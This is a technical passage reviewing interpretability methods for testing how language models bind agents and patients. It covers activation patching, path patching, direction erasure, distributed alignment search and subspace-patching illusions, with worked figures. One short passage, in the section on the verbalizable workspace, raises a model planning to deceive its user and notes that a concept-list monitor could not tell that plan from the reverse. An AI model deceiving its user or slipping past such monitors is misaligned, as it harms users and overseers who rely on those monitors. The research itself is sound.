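A patch that merely damages the model raises the logit difference, because the corrupted run starts with a preference for the wrong noun. A score of 0.6 therefore does not mean that the activation holds 60% of the information about roles. In the example, removing the preference altogether would bring the difference to 0 and give a score of 0.4. If the two prompts had started at +3 and −3, the same damage would give a score of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two answers separately, since a real transfer should make "teacher" more likely and "pilot" less likely.

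Patching can affect a model's output almost entirely by removing the original activation. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied indirect object identification, in which the right answer is the name that the prompt mentions only once. An early training checkpoint of Pythia-160M still preferred the repeated name. Patching the second mention of that name with activations from a matched sentence raised the logit difference by 0.953, but random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.920. In the fully trained model, the two replacements lowered the logit difference by 4.123 and 4.126. The matched sentence therefore contributed almost nothing to either effect.

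Their stricter measure compares the correct name with the stronger of the repeated name and a name absent from the prompt. In a role study, the absent noun could be "doctor". A patch that only suppresses "pilot" would then barely improve this measure if "doctor" became a strong competitor.

A role study needs at least three controls. The first is a random vector of the same length, and the second is an activation from an unrelated sentence, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends. The third is the question "Who was pushed?", for which a patch that transfers the roles should favour "pilot" instead of "teacher".

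### From positions to heads to paths

Most studies start with the residual stream, because it contains everything the model has computed at a position so far. Patching it at one layer and token position at a time produces a map of scores, with layers on one axis and tokens on the other. For a 14-token prompt and the 32 layers of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), this takes 448 patched runs per sentence pair.

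When the prompts differ in a single word, two corners of the map have a score of 1. Replacing that word's initial vector turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, and replacing the final token's vector after the last layer restores the clean prediction, which depends only on that vector. The layers and positions worth studying are between these corners.

Once the map shows roughly where information moves, researchers patch the outputs of single attention heads in those layers. They can also patch only part of a head. Dahiya and Blondin replaced just the value vectors that a group of heads read from the first mention of the repeated name, and kept the heads' attention weights unchanged. The heads' output changed to match the substituted name, which is good evidence that they copy names. The complementary experiment for roles would patch only a head's attention weights to test whether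 the head selects the agent.

Patching several layers at once gives clearer peaks, but these can be misleading. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Zhang and Nanda found that patching 3, 5 or 10 adjacent feed-forward layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. Such a peak reflects the combined effect of the whole window of layers, and they advise trying single layers first.

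The finest version is path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves the rest of its input alone. The residual stream is a sum, so for a direct path the new input to the receiving head is

*x*′ = *x* − *a*_corrupted + *a*_clean

where *x* is the head's original input and *a* is the output of the sending head in each run. Suppose head A marks a clause as passive and head B copies a noun to the answer. Patching A may change the answer because B uses the mark. It may also change the answer because A affects the output directly, while B only strengthens or weakens that effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these two arrangements look identical under ordinary patching, and that path patching can separate them.

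GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one comes in an earlier layer than the other, so it makes sense to leave paths until last. (Approximations based on gradients can speed up the search.)

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The procedure above copies clean activations into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. It tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run, or noising, tests whether the original activation is necessary to keep it. The two tests can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two simple arrangements of heads:

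| Arrangement | Restore one head | Break one head |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both heads | No effect | Answer lost |
| Either head is enough | Answer restored | No effect |

In a passive sentence, finding the agent may require two heads working together, one that detects the passive and another that collects the noun after "by". A researcher who only restores activations would miss these heads. Several heads may also be able to copy the chosen noun to the answer, and because they are interchangeable, the researcher would miss them by only breaking activations.

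Sufficiency also doesn't show that a component helped work out the roles. A late head can restore the answer because its clean activation already contains the results of all the earlier steps that fed into it.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how far the two directions diverge. They show that

effect of breaking = effect of restoring + interaction

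where the interaction is the amount by which a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. For head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, restoring the clean activation raised the logit difference by 2.575 on indirect object identification. Breaking it lowered the difference by only 0.294. Other heads had almost no effect when restored but clear effects when broken.

The divergence depends on how similar the prompts are. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names, the head rankings from the two directions had a correlation of 0.919. When they replaced all the names with new ones, the correlation fell to 0.509, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

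With role swaps, the same run can count as either restoring or breaking. Copying an activation from "The teacher pushed the pilot" into "The pilot pushed the teacher" counts as restoring if the teacher sentence is the clean one, and as breaking if the pilot sentence is. The proportion restored in one description equals the proportion broken in the other. Using every pair both ways round therefore always gives identical averages for the two directions, so their agreement is not extra evidence. To separate sufficiency from necessity, a study also needs corrupted sentences about other people, such as "The doctor pushed the farmer".

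Effects measured one at a time may not add up either. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a direct test of whether head B's effect stays the same after head A changes. It needs four outputs:

*T* = *Y*(both changed) − *Y*(only A changed) − *Y*(only B changed) + *Y*(neither changed)

The experimenter has to hold B fixed while changing A, because otherwise B would recompute. Suppose the logit difference is +3 with no change, +2 after changing A and +1 after changing B. If the effects add, changing both gives 0 and *T* is 0. If changing both gives +1.5, *T* is 1.5, and changing B lowers the logit difference by only 0.5 once A has changed, compared with 2 when B is changed alone.

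For pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification, *T* was typically 2.62% of the later head's own effect, though it was much higher in individual cases. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found large interactions, but these were between one head and the rest of the model, so the two results are compatible. Kadu and colleagues held the later head's output fixed, so their test excludes interactions in which the earlier head changes that output. In a role circuit, heads may interact mainly in this way.

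### How the corrupted prompt and the metric change the answer

Patching can find only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which patches models on multiple-choice questions, goes as far as to write that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Starting from "The teacher pushed the pilot. Who pushed someone?", a researcher could make at least five changes:

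| Change | Corrupted version | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the agent | The doctor pushed the pilot. | Who the agent is |
| Swap the nouns | The pilot pushed the teacher. | Which noun has which role, and which comes first |
| Change the voice | The teacher was pushed by the pilot. | Roles and grammar, but not the order of the nouns |
| Replace both people | The doctor pushed the farmer. | Who both participants are |
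| Change the question | Who was pushed? | Which role the answer requires |

Changing a sentence in only one way can miss relevant heads. For example, a head that detects passives should behave the same way in "The teacher was pushed by the pilot" and "The pilot was pushed by the teacher", so patching between those sentences would not reveal it, even if the model could not find the agent without it. Patching between an active and a passive sentence could reveal it.

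Zhang and Nanda found a large effect of this kind in GPT-2 Small. Three heads in the model's circuit for indirect object identification copy the correct name to the output. Patching detected at most one of them when the corrupted prompts changed only the second mention of the repeated name, but nearly every version of the method found all three when the prompts changed the first mentions of both names.

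The choice between swapped words and random noise also affects the results. On normal prompts, the three copying heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After noise, their weights on the two names were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide them then gave a score of only 0.49, compared with 1.04 when the corrupted prompt had swapped names. The noise had evidently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, prefers activations from real alternative prompts because the component would actually produce these values.

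Even then, patching can produce an unnatural combination of activations. After a role swap, the activation at the full stop may encode one assignment of roles while those at the nouns before it still indicate the other. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their normal range. This is sometimes harmless, but it can also trigger computations the model does not normally use.

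Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for successful interventions that depended on individual neurons behaving abnormally. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, these made up at most 0.8% of successes. The share was about 30% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, but in that test the researchers trained a single direction to produce the desired answer instead of copying a whole activation. The low figures are reassuring but not conclusive, because the method is less reliable when each neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is abnormal.

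Measuring probability instead of logit difference can hide components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted prompts, the average probability of the originally correct name was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They therefore missed head 10 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, which lowers that name's probability, when they measured probability. They found it with the logit difference, which has no such floor.

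Probability can also exaggerate the effect of a patch. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The choice of metric also affects how important each token position appears. In GPT-2 XL, the last token of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics and giving most weight to the logit difference where they disagree.

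### Zhang and McCoy's active-to-passive experiment

Zhang and McCoy patched activations between prompts in which an active sentence comes before an unfinished passive one. The source prompt begins "the linguist will see the student", and the destination prompt begins "the actor will see the student". Both continue "the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist" in the source and "actor" in the destination. They copied the residual stream from the source into the destination at every layer and each of the 14 token positions, in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. In early layers, the patch moved the prediction toward "linguist" when applied at the subject of the active sentence, where the prompts differ. In late layers, it had this effect at the final token, where the model predicts the next word.

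They then tested whether tensor product representations, in which a vector stores each filler multiplied by its role, could replace one of the two runs. They fitted this formula to the activations of each layer and calculated the difference between the two prompts as

*W*((*f*_linguist − *f*_actor) ⊗ *r*_subject)

Applying this difference to the activation from one prompt gives an estimate of the activation from the other. Patches built this way had almost the same effects as ordinary ones:

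| Model | Correlation between the two sets of scores | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.9998 | 0.00098 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99999 | 0.00052 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99991 | 0.00135 |

This is causal evidence, which the probes could not provide. The models use the identity of the first noun to complete the passive, and that information reaches the final token by the late layers. The calculated difference also captures whatever part of the activation matters for this behaviour. The exact figures are less impressive than they look, because the effect is concentrated at one or two positions. Most of the map is therefore near zero, where any two reasonable methods will agree.

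The result does not show that the models represent agents. "Student" appears twice in each prompt and "linguist" only once, so a model can succeed by naming the person not yet mentioned in the second sentence. This is essentially the rule for indirect object identification, and it requires no information about who saw whom.

The experiment is also a weak test of the tensor product itself. The changed noun is always the subject, so *r*_subject never varies, and the formula reduces to one fixed vector for each noun:

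*g*_linguist − *g*_actor, where *g*_noun = *W*(*f*_noun ⊗ *r*_subject)

The patching results would be the same if the model had a separate, unrelated vector for every noun in subject position. Zhang and McCoy have better evidence for reusable noun and role vectors from another experiment, in which they fitted their formula to sentences where certain nouns never appeared as subjects and certain others never appeared as objects. The formula still accounted for 95% of the variation in sentences with those combinations, compared with 97% in ordinary test sentences. But that experiment used models designed to produce sentence vectors, and it involved no patching.

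They report no control using a role swap, a random vector or a patch from an unrelated sentence, and they do not give the number of prompt pairs. Damage is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the effective position moves in an orderly way and the calculated patches depend on the particular nouns. Another useful control would replace the subject's role vector in the formula with the object's. If that patch worked equally well, the role part of the formula would contribute nothing.

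### Replacing one noun and swapping two

In Zhang and McCoy's prompts, one filler replaces another and the roles stay the same. Finding out where a model settles the roles requires keeping the fillers and exchanging their roles, as in the reversed pairs of Denning and colleagues. With a question added, the two designs are:

| Design | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
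| Filler replacement | The teacher pushed the pilot. Who pushed someone? The | The doctor pushed the pilot. Who pushed someone? The | teacher − doctor |
| Role swap | The teacher pushed the pilot. Who pushed someone? The | The pilot pushed the teacher. Who pushed someone? The | teacher − pilot |

Under the tensor product account, the change at a position that stores the whole sentence is, before the transformation *W*:

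filler replacement: (*f*_teacher − *f*_doctor) ⊗ *r*_agent

role swap: (*f*_teacher − *f*_pilot) ⊗ (*r*_agent − *r*_patient)

If a position encodes both people but not who did what, the two role vectors are equal there, so a role swap does not change the activation. A filler replacement still changes it, because "doctor" has become "teacher". A filler replacement therefore shows where a noun's identity is encoded, with or without its role, while a role swap has an effect only where the two role assignments produce different activations.

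The best positions to patch in a role swap are those with the same word in both prompts. Patching only the first noun's initial vector turns the corrupted sentence into "The teacher pushed the teacher", and the model will probably answer "teacher" however it represents roles. Patching both nouns' initial vectors reproduces the clean prompt, so the score is always 1. The full stop has the same initial vector in both prompts, so any effect of patching there must come from information that earlier layers moved to that position.

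Swapping the nouns also changes which one comes first, so a third pair is necessary. "The teacher pushed the pilot" and "The teacher was pushed by the pilot" have the same first noun and the same subject, but opposite roles. Their lengths differ, so the patch has to match the full stops by label instead of by position number. If the full stop in some middle layer influences the answer, the three pairs predict different scores depending on what it carries:

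| What the full stop carries | Filler replacement | Role swap | Change of voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both nouns, without order or roles | Above 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The nouns and which came first or was the subject | Above 0 | Above 0 | 0 |
| Only whether the sentence is passive | 0 | 0 | Above 0 |
| Which noun has which role | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 |

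The third row describes a serious possibility. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied how Gemma-2-2B-IT retrieves one of 3 to 20 groups of linked items from a prompt. One of the model's mechanisms depends on a group's position in the list and works worst for groups in the middle. A sentence about two people has no middle position, so this mechanism could work very well there.

The last row also has an alternative explanation, because the same three results would occur if the full stop carried both the order of the nouns and the voice of the sentence. Clefts can help separate the two explanations. "It was the pilot who the teacher pushed" is active and mentions the pilot first, but the teacher is the agent. A model that relied only on order and voice would treat it like "The pilot pushed the teacher".

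The effect of a role swap depends on the layer as well as the position. In the last layers, a role swap at the final "The" will score close to 1 whatever the mechanism, because the activation there already contains the answer. If the model assigns roles while processing the sentence and uses that assignment later, a role swap should already have an effect at the full stop. If it instead attends back to the nouns only when processing the question, a role swap should have an effect only at positions after the full stop.

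A score of zero at the full stop is harder to interpret than a positive score. According to *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, an unchanged output means the model encodes the relevant information elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists other explanations, including a patched value that does not fit its new context and several circuits that do the same work. For example, after a role swap at the full stop, later heads can still read the corrupted order directly from the nouns. Backup heads can also hide an effect, although Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which they compensated for only about 70% of the loss. Patching the full stop, verb and nouns together, then leaving out one position at a time, would show whether the full stop contributes anything the other positions do not.

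## Editing a role direction inside the model

Patching a whole activation moves everything it contains, so a successful patch at the full stop may carry the nouns, their order and the grammar along with the roles. Editing a single direction is more selective. If a probe or a comparison of average activations has found a direction along which agents and patients differ, a researcher can change an activation along that direction only and see whether the model's answer changes.

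### Four edits

Let *h* be an activation and *v* a vector of length 1 pointing from patients towards agents. The simplest way to find *v* is to subtract the average activation of patient nouns from that of agent nouns and rescale the result. The dot product *v* · *h* is the activation's current value along this direction.

| Edit | Formula | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Add | *h*′ = *h* + *c v* | Whether the model now treats the noun as the agent |
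| Subtract | *h*′ = *h* − *c v* | Whether the model now treats the noun as the patient |
| Erase | *h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h*) *v* | Whether the model needs this information |
| Swap | *h*′ = *h* + (*v* · *h*_source − *v* · *h*) *v* | Whether the value from another sentence brings its role with it |

Adding and subtracting are forms of steering, and *c* sets their strength. Suppose *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (2, 1), so the value of *h* along *v* is 2. Erasing gives (0.8, −0.6), with a value of 0. Swapping in a value of −1 from a patient gives (0.2, −1.4). Adding with *c* = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), with a value of 5, which may be higher than any real sentence produces.

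All four edits assume that one direction works for many nouns. Under the tensor product account, no such direction exists at the end of a sentence, but there could be one at the noun. Dawlah and colleagues found some support for this at the noun, where their probes identified the roles of unfamiliar noun pairs 59% of the time in Qwen3.6-27B, 64% in Gemma-3-12B and 60% in Gemma-3-27B-IT.

These figures are better than they look. A left-to-right model produces the same vector at "doctor" in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". A probe at the noun can therefore be right on only one of the two, and its accuracy on a balanced set of actives and passives cannot exceed 75%.

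### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, gave the first clear statement of how to turn a probe into a causal test. If a model uses a property, removing it should harm the model's predictions. Their procedure trains a linear classifier with weights *W* to predict the property, then removes from every activation the part that *W* can read. It trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats both steps until a classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. The result is

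*h*′ = *P h*, where *W P* = 0 for every classifier's *W*

With a single direction, this is the erasing formula in the table.

Deleting anything from an activation may hurt performance, so one control erases the same number of random directions. Another control gives the model the correct label as an extra input and retrains the output layer. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. The table shows how well BERT-base predicted words after directions were erased from its final 768-number vectors.

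| Property | Directions erased | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
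| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the damage from erasure (p = 0.87).

Of these properties, grammatical relations such as subject and object are the closest to semantic roles, but the evidence for them is the weakest. Erasing them removed 738 of 768 directions, leaving only 30, so erasing random directions did nearly as much harm. When BERT had to predict masked words, as it does in training, accuracy fell to 4.67% with either kind of erasure. Returning the labels for unmasked words restored accuracy only to 74%, so the erasure had also removed other information.

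Agent and patient are only two labels, so erasing them should take far fewer directions. The sentences still need varied structures, because if they are all active, erasing "agent" also erases "subject". The method removes only the information a linear classifier can detect, and later layers may be able to use what remains.

### Learning which subspace to swap

The direction that best separates agents from patients may not be the one the model uses. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, instead looks for directions that change the output in the predicted way when swapped. It rotates the activations of two sentences, copies the first *k* rotated coordinates from the source sentence to the base sentence, and rotates the result back:

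*h*′ = *R*⁻¹ (*D R h*_source + (*I* − *D*) *R h*_base)

*R* is the rotation, *I* is the identity matrix, and *D* keeps the first *k* coordinates and sets the others to zero. When *k* is 1, this is the swapping formula above. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small program with named variables, which predicts the answer after each swap. Gradient descent then adjusts *R*, but not the model, to make the model's answers match these predictions. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in new examples that give the predicted answer.

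A small network from Geiger and colleagues' paper shows why the rotation matters. It has two neurons and should output "true" only when both inputs are 1. Each neuron mixes the inputs, as if someone had rotated them by 20 degrees:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The output is true if *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8 is above 0. If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), copying the first input's value from source to base should turn the output from false to true. But copying neuron *h*₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still false. Rotating the neurons back by 20 degrees makes the first coordinate equal to the first input, so copying that coordinate turns the output true.

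Even when DAS reaches perfect accuracy, the model may be using a simpler mechanism than the one tested. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by one word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a subspace that seemed to encode whether the first word implied the second, with 100% accuracy, but the subspace consisted of separate representations of the two words. A subspace that seems to encode "the teacher is the agent" could likewise encode only two nouns and their order.

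Finding a subspace for one hypothesis does not rule out others either. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies a related binding problem. In a text where a technician uses "they" and a customer uses "she", the model must later choose the technician's pronoun. It could use the pronoun bound to the technician, the most recent pronoun, or the stereotypical one.

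The team used a version of DAS from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which learns the size of the subspace instead of having the researcher set *k*. They searched six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and found a subspace for each of the three hypotheses in all of them. In Gemma-2-9B, the best scores were 1.00 for binding, 1.00 for recency and 0.90 for stereotype. The binding and stereotype subspaces behaved much alike, but the recency subspace was distinct.

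A role study should therefore include source sentences for which competing hypotheses predict different answers. For example, the base prompt could be "The teacher pushed the pilot. Who pushed someone? The". The source sentences below mention other people, so the swap cannot succeed by copying a name from them.

| Source sentence | If the subspace records whether the first noun is the agent | If it records active or passive | If it records whether the first noun is the subject |
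|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor pushed the farmer. | Teacher | Teacher | Teacher |
| The doctor was pushed by the farmer. | Pilot | Pilot | Teacher |
| It was the doctor who the farmer pushed. | Pilot | Teacher | Pilot |

### A list of concepts or a record of roles

Dawlah and colleagues ask in their title whether a model holds only "a bag of concepts". They are asking about the verbalizable workspace, a part of the residual stream that Gurnee and colleagues proposed earlier in 2026. Each word in the vocabulary has a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word. The workspace at a given token consists of the few most active of these directions, so people can read it as a list of words.

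Such a list could help monitor a model's reasoning, but only if it also records who does what. A plan by the model to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a plan by the user to deceive the model. If the workspace is a bag of concepts, a monitor that reads it cannot tell these plans apart.

Linear probes showed that the models represent roles, but mostly outside the workspace. At the end of the sentence, probe accuracy was 57% to 59% from the workspace, 59% to 64% from a random subspace of the same size, and 95% to 98% from the rest of the residual stream.

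The causal test used the 2,400 sentences described earlier, arranged in 600 families of four. Within a family, a target noun such as "doctor" is the agent or the patient and comes first or second. At a layer about three-quarters of the way through each model, the team changed the activation at the target noun:

*h*′ = *h* + *s c r*

Here *r* is a direction fitted for that noun, *c* is the strength, and *s* is +1 to push towards agent or −1 to push towards patient.

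They fitted *r* in two ways. One was to subtract average activations, as described above. The other was to take the gradient of the model's preference for the noun as the answer to "Who treated someone?" and average it over many sentences. The averaged gradient gives the direction in which a small change most increases that preference.

### The binding score

A push may make the model say "doctor" more often without changing who it takes to be the agent. The binding score is meant to separate these effects:

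*dG*(*s*) = [*L*(agent, push *s*) − *L*(patient, push *s*)] − [*L*(agent, no edit) − *L*(patient, no edit)]

*BS* = −(*dG*(towards agent) + *dG*(towards patient)) / 2

*L* is the log-odds that the model answers with the target noun rather than the other noun, averaged over the two word orders. The first bracket is the gap between agent and patient sentences after the push, and the second is the gap without a push, so *dG* is the change in the gap. The minus sign makes the score positive when the gap shrinks.

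In the doctor and lawyer family, *L* averages 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient. The other rows show what two hypothetical kinds of edit would do.

| Push | *L*, doctor is agent | *L*, doctor is patient | Gap | *dG* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.56 | −1.69 | 10.25 | |
| Makes the doctor the agent | 8.56 | 8.56 | 0 | −10.25 |
| Makes the doctor the patient | −1.69 | −1.69 | 0 | −10.25 |
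| Favours the word "doctor" | 9.56 | −0.69 | 10.25 | 0 |
| Disfavours the word "doctor" | 7.56 | −2.69 | 10.25 | 0 |

Pushes that completely rewrite the role give a binding score of 10.25, while pushes that only change the preference for a word give 0.

Three controls applied edits of the same strength in other directions. The first was a random direction, and the second was the direction for a noun absent from the sentence, such as "chef". The third was a shuffled-label direction, fitted after randomly swapping the agent and patient labels, to check whether the result depended on roles or on quirks of the sentences. Swapping labels does not change an average gradient, so for that method the team randomly reversed the signs of the gradients. The team counted a result as evidence of binding only if the average score was above the range of the control scores.

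It did not in any of the three models. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, stronger pushes had more effect on the answer, but the binding score stayed close to that of the absent noun:

| Strength *c* | Average shift in log-odds | Binding score | Score for an absent noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.328 | −0.013 | −0.016 |
| 128 | 0.645 | −0.057 | −0.056 |
| 256 | 1.255 | −0.181 | −0.216 |

In Gemma-3-12B, the fitted direction scored −0.014 and the absent noun scored −0.031. In Qwen3.6-27B, the scores were −0.001 and −0.005, and the push did not reliably steer the answer.

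Dawlah and colleagues conclude that these directions affect what a model reports about roles but not how it assigns them. The steering result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, even apart from their failed check on the strength of the editing method. The gradient direction is by definition one that changes the answer, and swapping all the role labels would leave it the same, so it was unlikely to be a role direction. The alternative direction, based on averages, was too unstable to use at the end of the sentence.

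The binding score can also miss a real role direction. If a small push makes the doctor slightly more agent-like in both kinds of sentence, *L* may rise equally in both, and the score is zero. The score becomes positive only when the effect levels off in sentences where the doctor is already the agent. The pushes were probably too weak to level off, because they moved the answer by only about 1, compared with a natural gap of about 10 in the example, and doubling their strength almost exactly doubled the shift.

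Editing at the noun's position is a further problem, because when "doctor" comes first in an active or passive sentence, that position does not yet encode a role to edit.

The only positive causal result is the drop in role accuracy described earlier, which occurred when the team erased the ten most active workspace directions at the noun in Gemma-3-27B-IT. Two other ways of calculating the workspace gave similar results, but erasing the directions at the end of the sentence did no damage specific to roles. The workspace in this model is therefore more than "a bag of concepts", although the result does not show what kind of role information it holds.

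### Rewriting fillers and roles in GPT-OSS

Much larger edits can work very reliably. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, edited GPT-OSS-20B using the tensor product account, in which an activation is a transformed sum of fillers multiplied by roles. They first fitted vectors for the fillers and roles to the model's activations. They could then replace a filler or change its role by subtracting one term and adding another:

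new filler: *h*′ = *h* − *W*(*f*_old ⊗ *r*) + *W*(*f*_new ⊗ *r*)

new role: *h*′ = *h* − *W*(*f* ⊗ *r*_old) + *W*(*f* ⊗ *r*_new)

For example, the input might be "The economists stopped the polite tourists". Subtracting the direction for "polite" as an adjective of the object and adding the direction for "polite" as an adjective of the subject should make GPT-OSS behave as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Each token's vector also contains information about earlier words, so the team edited the vectors of all affected tokens in every layer.

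The edits had an average success rate of 90.3% across 31 types, tested on tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar with 100 examples of each.

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in a sum | 97.8% |
| Replace an item in a list in computer code | 99% |
| Change which function the code calls | 95% |
| Exchange the positions of two numbers | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
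| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the gardener" in the same way | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause in the same way | 95.8% |

The edited model had to produce a specific new answer, so general damage to the model cannot explain these results. McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the edits simply changed word order. Edits that followed the sentence's structure usually succeeded at least 94% of the time, while those that followed only linear order mostly failed. In some sentences with relative clauses, however, order-based edits succeeded 38% to 53% of the time.

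Editing only the target token worked almost as well as the full edit for replacing a filler, but much less well for changing a role. So in GPT-OSS, information about a word's identity is mostly at the word's own position, while information about its place in the structure is spread over many tokens. This is another reason to be cautious about Dawlah and colleagues' null result, which came from editing one token at one layer.

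The roles in these experiments are grammatical positions such as "subject noun", and the input sentences have active main clauses. The edits therefore do not show that GPT-OSS represents agents as distinct from subjects. A direct test would fit an agent vector to active sentences and use it to change who did what in passive sentences.

Another result from the same paper suggests that such a test might fail at the full stop. McCoy and colleagues approximated the full stop's vector in seven models, including GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, for sentences with varied structures, including passives. Roles based on a word's linear position approximated the vector much better than roles based on grammar, so these vectors seem to encode mainly word order.

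### Edits that leave the normal range

Any of these edits can produce activations that no sentence would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* has a worked example in which adding an average difference changes the answer for the wrong reason. Call its two classes agent and patient:

- agents: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- patients: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

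The average difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One neuron in the next layer computes *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero for all four natural activations. Adding the average difference to the first patient gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the neuron now outputs 0.5. The network classifies the edited patient as an agent only because of this neuron. Real agents never activate it, so the edit's success does not show how the network recognises agents.

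Such a change can also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the same edit gives the expected answer in some contexts and an unrelated third answer in others. The paper recommends testing edits in varied contexts and reporting how far the edits move activations from their natural range.

A swap that pushes activations outside their natural range is harmless, at least for claims about the model's output, if the departure doesn't affect later layers. Researchers can reduce the remaining risk by penalising swaps that produce activations unlike the natural ones for the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the activations produced by distributed alignment search (DAS) closer to the natural range without lowering the method's accuracy.

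### The dispute over subspace patching

An edit can also work through a pathway that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when a direction combines two unrelated parts. The disconnected part differs between the two inputs but cannot affect the output, while the dormant part could affect the output but is the same for both inputs.

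"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" gives the example of a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three neurons. The neurons hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃. Only the third neuron carries the signal, because the first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant. When the input is 1, the neurons hold (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from an input of 5, along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally, changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works by using the difference in the first neuron to activate the second. It leaves the third neuron unchanged, so it only appears to have found where the network keeps *x*.

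Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to find a direction that records which of the two names came first. The figures below show how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A figure above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Feed-forward layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
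|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that can affect later computation | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

In the feed-forward layer, removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of its effect, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the direction kept most of its effect without that part. There, the team counted a part as able to affect later computation if three attention heads known to copy names could read it.

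Misleading directions should be common in feed-forward layers. In GPT-2 Small, each such layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space cannot affect the output. When Makelov and colleagues replaced a layer's weights with random ones, they found a direction with a stronger effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that these results are illusions. They consider the results facts about the model's geometry, since natural activations often vary in ways that later layers ignore. They also argue that the test for an illusion would reject the correct direction in the three-neuron network. When they keep only the part of the third neuron's direction that can affect the output, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5.

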